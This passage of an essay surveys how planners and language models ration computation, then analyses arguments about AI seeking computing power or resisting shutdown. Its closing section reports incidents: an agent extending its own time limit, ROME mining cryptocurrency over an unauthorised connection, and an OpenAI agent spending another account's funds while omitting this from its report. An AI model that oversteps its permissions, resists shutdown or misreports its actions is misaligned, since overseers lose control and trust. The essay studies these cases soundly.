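Here x is the question, z the chain, y the right answer and l(z) the number of tokens in the chain. π is the probability the model assigns to the answer, and γ is the penalty per token. If the chain raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.8, the first two terms come to ln 8, or about 2.1. De Sabbata and colleagues set γ to 0.1, so ten more tokens are worth writing only if they multiply that probability by at least 2.7.

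In each round of training, the model writes four chains for each question. RaM scores them and keeps those that score above the average for that question. It then fine-tunes the original model on the chains it kept, adjusting the network's weights to make such chains more likely. The fine-tuned model writes the chains for the next round, and training runs for five rounds.

Suppose the four chains for one question turn out as follows. The score leaves out log π(y | x), which is the same for all four.

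| Tokens in the chain | Probability of the right answer afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | −7.6 |
| 40 | 0.60 | −4.5 |
| 60 | 0.90 | −6.1 |
| 90 | 0.95 | −9.1 |

The average is −6.8, so RaM keeps the 40- and 60-token chains. It discards the shortest because it was useless and the longest because the extra accuracy didn't justify 30 more tokens.

The term log π(y | x) is the same for every chain, so it cancels when RaM compares a chain with the average. The selection therefore doesn't depend on whether a chain did better than answering immediately, although that comparison defines the value of computation. Calculating RaM's reward also requires the right answer. RaM scores a computation after it has run, and only during training, whereas Russell and Wefald's formula estimates a computation's value beforehand.

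De Sabbata and colleagues trained two Llama models on 4,096 questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared RaM with STaR, an earlier method that keeps any reasoning chain that leads to the right answer, however long.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, worked examples in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 |
| 3 billion parameters, STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
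| 3 billion parameters, RaM | 50.1% | 171 |
| 8 billion parameters, worked examples in the prompt | 56.4% | 254 |
| 8 billion parameters, STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| 8 billion parameters, RaM | 63.5% | 146 |

RaM used 23 to 32 per cent fewer tokens than STaR. Its lead in accuracy is within the margin of error, so the token savings are the firmer result. The models also learned to reason at greater length on harder questions. On the smaller model, RaM's chains of reasoning were up to 50 per cent shorter for easy questions than for hard ones. De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if the untrained model could answer it without a chain.

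The trained model doesn't have to estimate anything to do this, since RaM doesn't require it to predict how long a chain of reasoning will be or how much the chain will help. A habit of writing less after certain kinds of question would produce the same results. The length penalty of 0.1 also isn't stored in the finished model as a number that someone could change.

Many other methods make a similar trade-off between performance and computation. In *From Efficiency to Adaptivity*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) write their common aim as maximizing performance minus a multiple of the computation used. They distinguish methods that train the model to meet this aim from methods that control an unchanged model while it runs. LASER, a training method, penalizes long reasoning more heavily on easy tasks. A simple control method stops the reasoning when the model's uncertainty falls below a threshold.

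### A limit that becomes a habit

Developers can also penalise length unintentionally. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, usually caps the length of each answer because long answers make training expensive. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) examined how models trained this way behave once the cap is removed.

They trained three small open models on maths problems, with a cap on the number of tokens per answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong or unfinished answer earned 0. They then tested the models on AIME, a maths competition. After training with a cap of about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B beat its untrained version by 34.8 percentage points when both had 4,000 tokens. When both had 64,000, the trained version scored 30.2 points lower. It used only about 5,000 tokens on average, while the untrained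 version used about 27,000. All 18 main runs, with different models, caps and random seeds, showed the same reversal.

The untrained model never finished an AIME answer within 4,000 tokens, so almost any training that taught it to finish would have produced part of the gain at that limit.

Zavidnyi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a cap of 8,000 tokens and changed one part of the training at a time.

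| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | AIME accuracy with 8,000 tokens | With 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Easier problems, which rarely reach the cap | 20.7% | 72.0% |
| A strong penalty for drifting from the original model | 32.4% | 70.1% |
| A forced answer whenever the cap cuts off the reasoning | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Imitating its own solutions that ended naturally within 4,000 tokens | 7.8% | 83.0% |
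| Imitating longer solutions cut off at 4,000 tokens | 18.5% | 40.4% |

Both runs in the last two rows used short, correct solutions and no reinforcement learning. The model stopped benefiting from extra tokens only in the run whose solutions someone had cut short. No version of the training kept both the full gain at 8,000 tokens and the original accuracy at 64,000.

The trained model may stop too early. To test this, Zavidnyi and colleagues deleted the final answer of the model trained with the 4,000-token cap, added the word "Wait" and made it continue, up to four times. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, its AIME accuracy did not rise. They conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself.

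The damage depends on the task. With the 8,000-token cap, the trained Qwen model lost only 2.2 points on a test of graduate-level science and 1.0 on a coding test, both at 64,000 tokens. Its average output on the coding test fell from about 38,000 tokens to 8,000. A developer who expected mostly tasks like these might welcome the change.

Zavidnyi and colleagues say that behaviour alone can't show whether a model represents the cap or has just shifted towards shorter answers. A habit of giving shorter answers is enough to explain their results. If the penalty for using tokens suddenly fell, a planner with a performance model and a penalty for time could work out that it should search for longer. These models instead kept to lengths that suited the old cap, much as Boddy and Dean's courier would keep using its old curves in a new city.

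### Letting the user set the effort

Some recent models, including ones from Qwen and DeepSeek, let users set how much reasoning to request. Zavidnyi and colleagues think, though they didn't test it, that training with such settings might reduce the problem, because the model would learn to treat the limit as a condition that varies rather than a fixed fact about every task.

They found that stating a numerical budget in the prompt has little effect unless the model's training included such cues. Wu and colleagues describe two ways to include them. LCPO gives the model a target length and penalizes it for missing the target. BudgetThinker inserts special tokens into the text during reasoning to indicate how much of the budget remains.

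An effort setting lets the user decide what an answer is worth. A programmer may choose a high setting for a subtle bug and a low one for a spelling mistake, based on experience with similar jobs. That experience is the programmer's own performance model, and the language model needs only a different habit for each setting. Within a setting, it may still vary the length of its reasoning from question to question, as RaM's models do.

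### Stopping the model from outside

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and adds a program that decides when to interrupt it. After each paragraph of reasoning, the program measures how confident the model would be if it had to answer then. It stops the reasoning if confidence rises above an upper threshold, which suggests the model has an answer, or falls below a lower one, which suggests the model won't solve the problem within its budget.

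The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens, because low confidence is normal at the start but a bad sign after thousands of tokens. A fixed lower threshold would catch only a model whose confidence was falling, while the rising one also catches a model whose confidence isn't improving.

These thresholds are hard to set by hand because confidence scores mean different things for different models and tasks. Wang and colleagues let the user choose an acceptable error rate instead. Stopping at the upper threshold with a wrong answer counts as an error of 1. Giving up at the lower threshold counts as an error equal to the share of current and later answers that would have been right. For example, if the program gives up at step 6 of 10, and the model would have answered wrongly at steps 6 and 7 but correctly at steps 8, 9 and 10, the error is 3/5.

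The program tries many thresholds on questions with known answers. It adds a safety margin to each measured error rate because a small sample can be misleading. It then picks the thresholds that waste the fewest steps while keeping the error rate below the user's limit. In one test, Wang and colleagues set the thresholds on about 50 competition problems and repeated this for 40 random samples. The error rate on new problems often exceeded the limit without the margin, but stayed below it when the margin was added.

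The lower threshold saved few tokens when three quarters of the problems were solvable. It saved far more when at least half were unsolvable, because a program with only an upper threshold lets most unsolvable problems run until the budget is gone. But the lower threshold became less reliable when the practice problems needed much shorter reasoning than the new ones. The guarantee assumes that the error rate changes in only one direction as a threshold moves, and small samples prevented a full check of this assumption.

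This program has a performance model, since its thresholds summarize how confidence tends to develop on problems the language model can and can't solve. The language model takes no part in the decision to stop, like the first phone in the earlier example, whose search a second phone could monitor and stop. The program treats the acceptable error rate as a standard to meet, which is closer to Simon's satisficing than to Horvitz's Protos, which weighed errors against the time needed to avoid them.

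### Dividing a budget among several questions

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can ration their reasoning across the questions in an exam as well as within each one. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 competition maths questions, with points marked beside each question, and the model had one token budget for the whole exam. It could work on the questions in any order, skip some or come back to them later. The study covered five open models and two preview versions of DeepSeek-V4, but none from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

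The models mostly worked through the exam from top to bottom, with a correlation of 0.68 between a question's position and the order in which they worked on it. Later questions tended to receive fewer tokens, and the correlation between position and tokens was −0.17 in exams with 5 questions and −0.48 in exams with 20. The points a question was worth had almost no effect. In the longest exams, the open models did substantial work on only 40 per cent of the questions on average.

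To estimate the return per token on each question, Fan and colleagues had each model attempt every question separately with a large budget. They divided the points for the question by the tokens the model used, counting wrong answers as zero. In exams of 10 questions, the questions the models chose to work on had a 59 per cent overlap with those offering the highest return, no better than a random choice, and a 76 per cent overlap with the earliest questions. The models used nearly a third of their tokens on questions they had failed with the large budget.

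The models used more tokens on harder questions, but this tendency weakened as the exams got longer. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models react to difficulty once they are working on a question, rather than anticipating it. Results were worst when the hardest questions came first and were worth the fewest points. The two DeepSeek models scored 16 to 19 points lower on such an exam than on one that put the easy, valuable questions first.

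Asking the models to plan their use of the budget raised the share of questions that the open models worked on, from 40 to 54 per cent in the longest exams, but didn't make them favour valuable questions. A much simpler scheme gave each question its own prompt and an equal share of the tokens. All seven models did better under this scheme when there were 20 questions, by 5 points on average, though they did slightly better with the shared budget when there were only 5. The comparison isn't quite fair, since separate prompts also stop the questions from interfering with one another.

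### Predicting the cost before answering

In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model for a similar exam. They describe it as a knapsack problem, like the one Conitzer and Sandholm found in the newspaper company's planning. The token budget is the knapsack's capacity, and each question can take up a small or large part of it, or be left out. The model sees all the questions at the start but must answer them in order and can't go back.

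For example, suppose the model has 1,024 tokens for three questions. The first would take 900 tokens, and the model has a 30 per cent chance of answering it correctly. The other two would take 400 tokens each, with a 90 per cent chance each. Attempting the first question would leave too few tokens for either of the others, so the expected score would be 0.3 correct answers, compared with 1.8 if the model skipped it and attempted the other two.

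Before each answer, Zhao and colleagues' model writes a tag to forecast the answer's length (fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512) or to show that it will skip the question. To train it, they collected the model's own solutions and labelled each question with the length the model had needed, or with "skip" if it kept failing. They then used reinforcement learning on three-question exams, where an answer earned a point only if it was correct and its length matched the tag.

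They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model. The results below are for papers that put harder questions early, with a maximum score of 3.

| Version | Score with 1,024 tokens | Score with 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Learned to write tags, no reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Full training without tags | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| Full training with tags | 1.12 | 0.93 |

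At 512 tokens, the fully trained model beat the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 0.49 without training for the task. Most of this improvement came from training, with or without forecasts. The version without tags did slightly better at 1,024 tokens, the budget used in training, but the tags helped at 512. Although this is only one comparison on one small model, it fits the difference between a habit and a performance model, because a forecast of length remains useful when the budget changes.

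The tag may also set the answer's length as well as predict it. The model controls how much it writes, so after predicting 256 to 512 tokens it can earn the point by writing an answer of that length. Zhao and colleagues' reward is the same whether the model predicts how many tokens it needs or picks a target and sticks to it. Either would help the model divide a budget, but only predicting its needs requires an accurate estimate of how hard a question is.

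### A separate controller for long tasks

An agent built on a language model may call the model hundreds of times during one task. Between calls, it has to decide whether to check an earlier result, repair it, try something new or stop. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) gives these decisions to a controller, which directs workers that do the object-level reasoning.

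In each cycle, the controller first updates a short written summary of the run's findings so far. It then lists possible computations without seeing the remaining budget, so that it doesn't rule out ideas that need many calls too soon. Next, it judges which option is worth the calls it would use, given how many remain. Finally, it either writes instructions for the workers and selects the earlier results each should see, or stops and submits an answer already in memory.

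If the task is a proof and the best attempt depends on one unverified lemma, the controller can assign a worker to check that lemma instead of requesting another complete proof. If the check fails, the controller can abandon the approach in the next cycle.

For comparison, Dahal and colleagues built an agent with the same workers that chose each action in a single call, after reading the whole history of the run. They tested both with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on proofs, visual puzzles, long reasoning problems and reconstructing computer programs. At the largest budgets, the four-stage controller scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and task, by about 4 points on average.

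Calls by the controller counted towards the budget, so these results include much of the computation used for metareasoning, unlike the node counts for MGSS2. With small budgets, these calls could hurt performance more than they helped. On program reconstruction with Opus 4.8, the controller scored 56.6 per cent to the simpler agent's 62.7 at 400 calls, but 67.2 to 65.3 at 1,200. Equal numbers of calls don't mean equal computing time, because some calls are much longer than others. The simpler agent also often stopped early. On program reconstruction with GPT-5.5, it used only about 18 per cent of its 1,200 calls.

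The controller's performance model consists of its written account and its judgements about which option is worth pursuing. Dahal and colleagues describe these judgements as qualitative, and didn't train the controller to estimate a value of computation. Still, for proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the controller ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 88 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Ranking by the workers' own confidence did so 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. On chess problems, the controller did worse than the simpler agent, apparently because more checking sometimes led it to abandon correct answers.

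These gains are compatible with the failures Fan and colleagues found, because the models' training and tasks differed. Fan and colleagues tested models without special training, which had to solve the questions and manage the budget in the same stream of text. Zhao and colleagues trained their model for the exam and did not let it choose the order of the questions. Dahal and colleagues' agent worked on one problem at a time, so it never had to give up one question for another. Its controller also judged existing work, which should be easier than estimating in advance what 20 unsolved questions will take. Fan and colleagues' planning prompt required that kind of estimate, which was the part that didn't work.

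The controller's success doesn't show that the underlying models ration their reasoning well by themselves. Dahal and colleagues changed the stages, the memory and the written account at once, so their experiment also doesn't show which of these made the difference.

### Choosing how carefully to imagine each step

Neural networks other than language models can also ration computation. Some robots plan with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. These planners usually use the same amount of computation for every imagined step, even though moving an arm through empty space is much easier to predict than pushing one block against another. *DeepJEPA* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the network determine how much computation each step receives.

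The planner around the network is standard. It generates a few hundred random sequences of actions and uses the network to predict where each would lead. The sequences predicted to end closest to the goal form what Jin and colleagues call the elite set. The planner then generates new sequences similar to those and repeats the process.

DeepJEPA passes each imagined step through the same small network between one and four times. After each pass, a part of the network called the continue head estimates whether another would noticeably improve the prediction. During training, Jin and colleagues could compare each pass's prediction with what happened next, so they labelled a further pass as worthwhile if it reduced the prediction error by more than 0.05 per cent. When the robot is planning, the outcome isn't known yet, so the continue head has to rely on what it learned in training.

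Jin and colleagues start from the value of computation, treating each pass as a computation and using a single-step rule to decide when to stop. They also prove a condition under which another pass can't affect the plan. Let γ be the gap in cost between the worst sequence in the elite set and the best one outside it. If every sequence's cost changes by less than γ/2, the elite set stays the same. For example, if the two costs are 4.0 and 4.6, a pass that changes every cost by less than 0.3 has no effect on the next round of planning, however much it improves the predictions.

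They tested DeepJEPA on simulated tasks such as reaching for a target and moving cubes.

| Task | Best result with a fixed number of passes | DeepJEPA | Average passes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 84.0% | 85.3% | 1.03 |
| One cube | 79.3% | 79.3% | 1.00 |
| Two cubes | 72.7% | 74.0% | 1.26 |
| Three cubes | 74.0% | 77.3% | 1.22 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 10.7% | 11.6% | 1.02 |

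Four passes on every step never did better than one, so extra computation alone didn't help. But the evidence that it helps to choose which steps get extra passes is weak. Each figure comes from 150 attempts, and the gain with three cubes is only five more successes. Jin and colleagues also tried five thresholds for the continue head and reported the best one for each task. With three cubes, only two of the five beat a single pass. At the strictest threshold, DeepJEPA averaged 1.00 passes but scored 1.3 points below the version fixed at one pass, which suggests how much the results vary by chance.

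The pattern of extra passes is more convincing. In the block-pushing task, DeepJEPA took more than one pass on about 1 per cent of steps just before the robot touched the block and on 9 per cent at the moment of contact, although it had not been given contact labels.

The continue head is a small performance model, because it predicts what the network's next computation will achieve. It predicts the effect on error, though, and the proof shows that reducing error can leave the plan unchanged. Jin and colleagues suggest that future versions could instead learn to predict whether another pass would change the elite set.

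## What a metareasoning planner represents about itself, and what the arguments need

DeepJEPA's continue head predicts whether another pass through the network will help. To argue that a planner would seek more computing power, one must also show that it has an action that gets it more, and that its model predicts the extra power would serve its goal. The goal must extend far enough into the future for the benefit to outweigh the trouble of getting it. Arguments about shutdown require the same conditions for an action that keeps the planner running.

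### Five systems compared

| System | Represents its speed and costs | Appears in the model it plans over | Can change its computing resources | Represents being stopped | Goal extends past the present problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anytime planner with a performance profile | Yes, as a curve and a cost of time | No | No | Only as a deadline for its answer | Usually not |
| MGSS*, the Othello program | As a cost of time and statistics about its estimates | No | No | No | No further than the game |
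| Lin and colleagues' planner | Fully in theory, by forecast in practice | In theory | No, but it can move to where thinking costs less | No | No |
| Language model trained to ration tokens | As a habit, or as a forecast of length | Not as a result of this training | No | Sometimes, as a token limit | No |
| Agent that runs code and uses other tools | Poorly, in tests so far | It can | If its permissions allow | It can | Depends on the task |

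An anytime planner can assign a probability to each time at which someone might interrupt it. In Russell and Subramanian's version, the machine resets itself after it acts, so nothing from one problem affects the next. An interruption therefore ends the current problem without leaving the planner worse off afterwards, and the planner has no action that would postpone it.

Russell and Wefald calculate the value of a search step in MGSS* from a "model of the base-level problem-solver". This model consists of the Othello statistics described earlier, although its name suggests a self-model. The programmer sets the cost of time, and MGSS* would run the same way if the programmer had chosen that cost with a different computer in mind.

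Lin and colleagues' planner is harder to classify because their formal model includes the planner's own state of computation. No action can speed up that computation, but one of their test worlds comes close to allowing this. In that world, each cycle of thinking carries a penalty of 100 in the starting cell and 10 elsewhere, so an agent can reduce the penalty by leaving the starting cell.

Suppose that one more cycle would save 40 on the rest of the journey, whether the agent runs it now or after the next move. An exact solution would count the later net saving of 30 as part of the value of moving. Their practical method ignores this saving because it makes the single-step assumption. The agent leaves the starting cell because thinking there isn't worth the penalty of 100, and only later finds that thinking has become worthwhile. To plan ahead for a lower penalty, an agent would need a map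 of where the penalty for thinking is high, but no description of its processor.

Training a language model to ration its tokens does not give it any new actions. The model may have learned a lot about servers and power supplies from other text, but if it can only write an answer, it can't use that knowledge to change the machine it runs on. The environment of an agent that runs code, however, often contains parts of the agent's own machinery. Such an agent may be able to edit the file that sets its time limit, or use the account that pays for its calls.

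### What a faster machine would be worth

The three-rule machine shows how much a planner could gain from extra speed. Doubling its speed cuts the running times of its rules from 2, 5 and 7 seconds to 1, 2.5 and 3.5, while the deadline still falls at random in the first ten seconds. The best rule, r₃, has quality 0.7 and now finishes before the deadline with probability 0.65, so running it alone is worth

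0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455

The other programs also improve:

| Program | Value on the original machine | Value on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| r₂ | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| r₃ | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| r₁r₂ | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| r₁r₃ | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| r₂r₃ | 0.25 | 0.455 |
| r₁r₂r₃ | 0.25 | 0.435 |

The best value rises from 0.25 to 0.455, so doubling the speed is worth up to 0.205 per problem. A machine that kept running r₂ alone would gain 0.125 and would have to change its program to get the rest. A machine that already ran r₂r₃ would get the full gain without changing its program, since r₃ would now sometimes finish in time.

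Each further doubling adds less, about 0.12 for the second and about 0.06 for the third. At any speed, the value cannot exceed 0.7, the quality of the best rule.

These figures give the designer a reason to buy a faster machine, but they don't yet give the program one, because none of its actions can change the machine. The program couldn't obtain the extra 0.205 even if it contained all the numbers in the table.

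### Adding the action to the model

Suppose the designer adds a "double my speed" action with a penalty p. The planner should take it for a single problem if 0.455 − p > 0.25, or p < 0.205. If the action instead takes d seconds, during which no rule can run and the deadline may arrive, the best value becomes 0.455 − 0.07d. The upgrade is then worthwhile only if it takes less than about 2.9 seconds.

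The result changes if the extra speed lasts. In the mail sorter, an upgrade with a penalty of 5 would never be worthwhile for one letter, but it would make up for that penalty after 25. The choice depends on how long a period the goal covers, as it did when the van's planner considered rewriting its search. The designer would also have to drop the assumption that each letter is a separate problem, because an upgrade made during one letter would affect all the later ones.

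Shutdown works the same way. If 1,000 letters remain and the machine can expect to score 0.25 points on each, switching it off loses an expected 250 points. An action that prevents the shutdown is worth up to 250 points to a planner that represents both the remaining letters and the effect of shutdown on them. For a planner that scores only the current letter, a shutdown after that letter loses nothing.

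People have made a similar point about AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its search covers only legal moves on a board, so more computing power would make it better at Go but would never lead it to plan to acquire hardware. But if its model also included a person who might unplug the computer, and predicted which moves would make that more likely, the best way to win could include keeping the person away from the plug, even though its goal was still to win at Go.

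### What a price on computation does and doesn't limit

The models in this field usually penalize the planner for computation, and Drexler expects such penalties to keep AI services narrow. A penalty limits how much computation a planner uses, but it doesn't by itself remove the gain from getting computation at a lower penalty.

The earlier planner has an expected quality of 1 − e^(−t/10) after t seconds, and each second subtracts 0.02 from its net value. It stops after 16.1 seconds, with a net value of 0.48. On a machine twice as fast, expected quality rises as 1 − e^(−t/5), and the planner stops after 11.5 seconds with a quality of 0.9 and a net value of 0.67. The faster machine therefore raises net value by 0.19. The planner runs for less time but does 43 per cent more work, because each unit of work takes half as long and so subtracts half as much from net value.

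This follows from the form of the problem. If c is the price of a second and Q(t) is the quality after t seconds, the best net value is

V*(c) = max over t of [ Q(t) − ct ]

When c falls slightly, V* rises by the reduction multiplied by the number of seconds the planner was going to use. Lowering c in the example from 0.02 to 0.019 therefore raises V* by about 0.016. A small reduction leaves V* unchanged only if the planner isn't computing at all, and is therefore useless, which in this example happens when c is 0.1 or more.

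The value of a faster processor depends on what the designer charges for. If the designer charges for each step of search and nobody is waiting for the answer, a faster processor has no value, because it does the same steps for the same total charge. A lower charge per step would still have value. If the charge represents an electricity bill, the planner could lower it by finding a cheaper supplier, provided that its model includes suppliers.

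If the charge is just a number in the utility function, no supplier can reduce it, and the planner has no reason to rewrite it. If the planner halved the charge from 0.02 to 0.01, its later searches would run for 23 seconds, and each would have a net value of 0.44 by its present utility function, less than the 0.48 it gets now.

Designers can penalize a planner for acquiring computing power as well as for using it. A penalty of 0.2 for buying the faster machine would be just enough to prevent the purchase for one problem, because the gain is 0.19. For two problems the gain would be 0.38, so the purchase would be worthwhile again. A fixed penalty therefore prevents the purchase only if the designer also limits how far the planner's goal extends.

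### Is metareasoning a step towards a self-model?

One can argue that metareasoning already provides half of what a planner needs to seek computing power. The calculation that gave 0.455 used only the quality and running time of each rule and the probability of each deadline. A planner that could rent a server but had no performance model could not calculate the server's value. With a performance model, it could halve the running times in the model and compare the results.

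The other half may need only a small change to the formal model. A designer using Lin and colleagues' combined state would have to let events in the world affect how quickly the computation advances. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also treats the two as closely related. Its list of choices a neural network can make during a computation includes both how much to compute and whether to access something outside.

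But someone still has to make this change, even if it is small on paper. A network that learns its own model might come to include servers in it without a designer's help, but that would be because servers appeared in its training data or affected its reward, not because it had become better at metareasoning.

The opposing argument is that a performance model and a self-model come from different kinds of data. A performance profile summarises past runs, usually on one machine. If that machine's speed never varied, the runs do not show what would happen at another speed. However many runs it recorded, the planner could learn accurately that ten seconds of search gives a quality of 0.63, but not that a different chip would reach the same quality in five seconds.

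The planner could learn this from more varied data. Many phones slow down in a low-power mode, and a planner that recorded the mode with each search could learn that charging the phone makes its searches faster. It would then represent one cause of its own speed, which is a small piece of a self-model. But it would learn this by recording an extra fact about the phone, and a planner could get much better at rationing its computation without recording that fact.

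A third view is that the planner's self-model hardly matters compared with its model of the environment. The look-up table from the debate over instrumental convergence needs no self-model, and neither does the argument, which *Tools want to become agents* also makes, that a tool's best plan will use the tool itself. On this view, it matters whether the planner's model connects computers to results, but labeling one of those computers "me" adds little.

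Suppose a mail-sorting planner's model contains three sorting machines, and it has records of letters reaching the right bins more often after a technician upgraded machine 2. The planner can request another upgrade for machine 2 without any record that it runs on that machine. If nobody has upgraded machine 2 before, the planner has no such records. It could still predict the effect from its own running times, but only if it represented those times as belonging to machine 2. A model of the environment can therefore be enough when the planner has past examples to learn from, but identifying itself helps it predict the effect of an upgrade that nobody has tried.

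### How well language models predict their own costs

If reasoning about computation and representing oneself were closely linked, we might expect agents that can change their own settings to estimate accurately how much computation their work will take. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* They ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. They also asked the models to look at the code and tools and predict, before starting work, how many tokens each problem would take.

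The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39. A straight-line forecast with that correlation would account for about 15 per cent of the variation. All the models underestimated their use. They predicted their output better than their input, which made up most of the cost.

The agent's input is hard to predict because the agent rereads the whole history of its work at every round. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, ten rounds take 110,000 tokens of input and twenty rounds take 420,000. An agent that expects ten rounds but needs twenty will underestimate its input by a factor of almost four.

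No forecaster could have predicted the totals exactly, because token use varied when the same model repeated the same problem. The longest run used about twice as many tokens as the shortest on average, and 30 times as many in extreme cases. Experts' estimates of difficulty also predicted token use only weakly. Of the tasks they expected to take a programmer under 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour.

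The models were also poor at stopping when they could not solve a problem. They generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to detect an unsolvable task. Some extra token use is reasonable, since it may take a while to discover that a problem is too hard, but that doesn't explain why the extra amount varied so much between models. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

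A separate program can also make such forecasts. Before an agent starts a task, *TokenCast (2026)* estimates how many tokens the task will use in total. It then revises its estimate of the remainder as the agent works, much as Hansen and Zilberstein's dynamic profiles did for older algorithms. It gives a range as well as a single figure, to help users plan their spending. The agent doesn't need access to the forecast for the method to work.

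Extra computation helps current agents even if they predict their needs badly. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models with different token limits, as reported in The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Success on software tasks rose by about 25 per cent when the limit went from one million tokens to ten million. No model with fewer than 30 million tokens completed one security task that takes a human expert about 20 hours. But on a medical benchmark, the models stopped improving within the standard token limit. The institute found that more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

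Bai and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off in the more expensive runs of the same problem, which seems to conflict with this. But the institute changed the limit, while Bai and colleagues compared runs that differed in cost under the same conditions. Some of those runs were probably long because they were going badly, since the most expensive ones contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

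These results suggest that the two kinds of self-knowledge are separate. MGSS* has a performance model but no self-model. Coding agents can often inspect and change the software around them, but they predict their own costs badly.

### Agents that changed their limits or took resources

An early case involved The AI Scientist, an automated research system that the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in 2024. Vesti.bg's *AI модел си редактира кода, за да удължи живота си* reports that the system sometimes tried to change its own code when it ran short of time. In one run it made the program launch itself in an endless loop. In another it reached its time limit and tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster.

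Ordinary error-fixing is a simpler explanation for the raised time limit than the Bulgarian headline's claim that an AI model edited its code to prolong its life. Programmers often raise a time limit when an experiment takes too long, and language models learn from a great deal of programmers' code. To do the same, the system only needed to treat the limit as an obstacle to finishing the experiment. The endless loop also fits this explanation better, because a system that modelled its own resources well would have had a reason to avoid it.

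A more serious case came from Alibaba's ROME, an agent trained to carry out software tasks. *Let It Flow (2025)*, the technical report on ROME, reports that a firewall detected suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attack. When the alerts recurred across several runs, they checked the times against their records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and had used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

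The agent did take control of computing power, but not in the way the instrumental arguments would lead us to expect. Mining diverted processors from training, and there is no sign that the agent used them to reason better. Money could be useful for many goals, but according to the report, these actions were neither requested nor required for the tasks. The report still calls them "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of its account, because an instrumental action is one that helps to achieve a goal.

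There are other possible explanations. Reinforcement learning makes an agent try many actions, and a useless one can persist if it doesn't lower the reward. ROME's developers also drew on examples of system administration, where connecting to other machines and starting background programs are routine. These examples may have made such actions more likely. The records show that the agent started the programs but don't establish why.

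Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* explains the mining as a side effect of training rather than a conscious decision. This doesn't settle whether the agent mined because it predicted mining would be useful, since training can also produce agents that choose actions for that reason. The article also says the behaviour did not appear during training, but *Let It Flow* reports that the alerts came from the training servers and matched particular training episodes.

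In a case from June 2026, the benefit to the task was clear. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* describes an internal OpenAI model that had to install programs on a test version of the Ethereum network. Installing them required a small fee in test currency, which has no real value, and the model had none. After failing to get any for free, it searched for other people's accounts, found one with enough of the currency and used it to pay the fee.

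The Tom's Guide article *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes parts of the model's reasoning. The model considered whether using the money was ethical and concluded that the money was effectively abandoned. Its final report on the task did not mention where the money had come from. OpenAI discovered this only in September and concluded that a model can replace an owner's permission with its own judgement about whether an action will do harm.

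This is an example of acquiring a resource as a means to an end. It also fits the view that a model of the environment can be enough, since the agent needed to represent the fee, the empty account and another account with money in it, but not its own processor or the possibility of being switched off. The fee paid for work by the test network and gave the agent no extra capacity to reason. The case is also partly ordinary error-fixing, since the agent was removing an obstacle to its task. But that doesn't make the action harmless, because the obstacle was that the agent had no money of its own to spend.

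Researchers could test these explanations by giving an agent two time limits it can change, one on its own process and one on another program whose results it needs. If the agent extends either limit only when that limit delays the task, ordinary problem-solving is enough to explain the behaviour. If it extends its own limit even when the extra time can't help with the task, it may be treating continued operation as useful in itself. The researchers would also need to vary how they describe the limits, because an agent that extends a limit marked "yours" might only be imitating machines in stories it was trained on.
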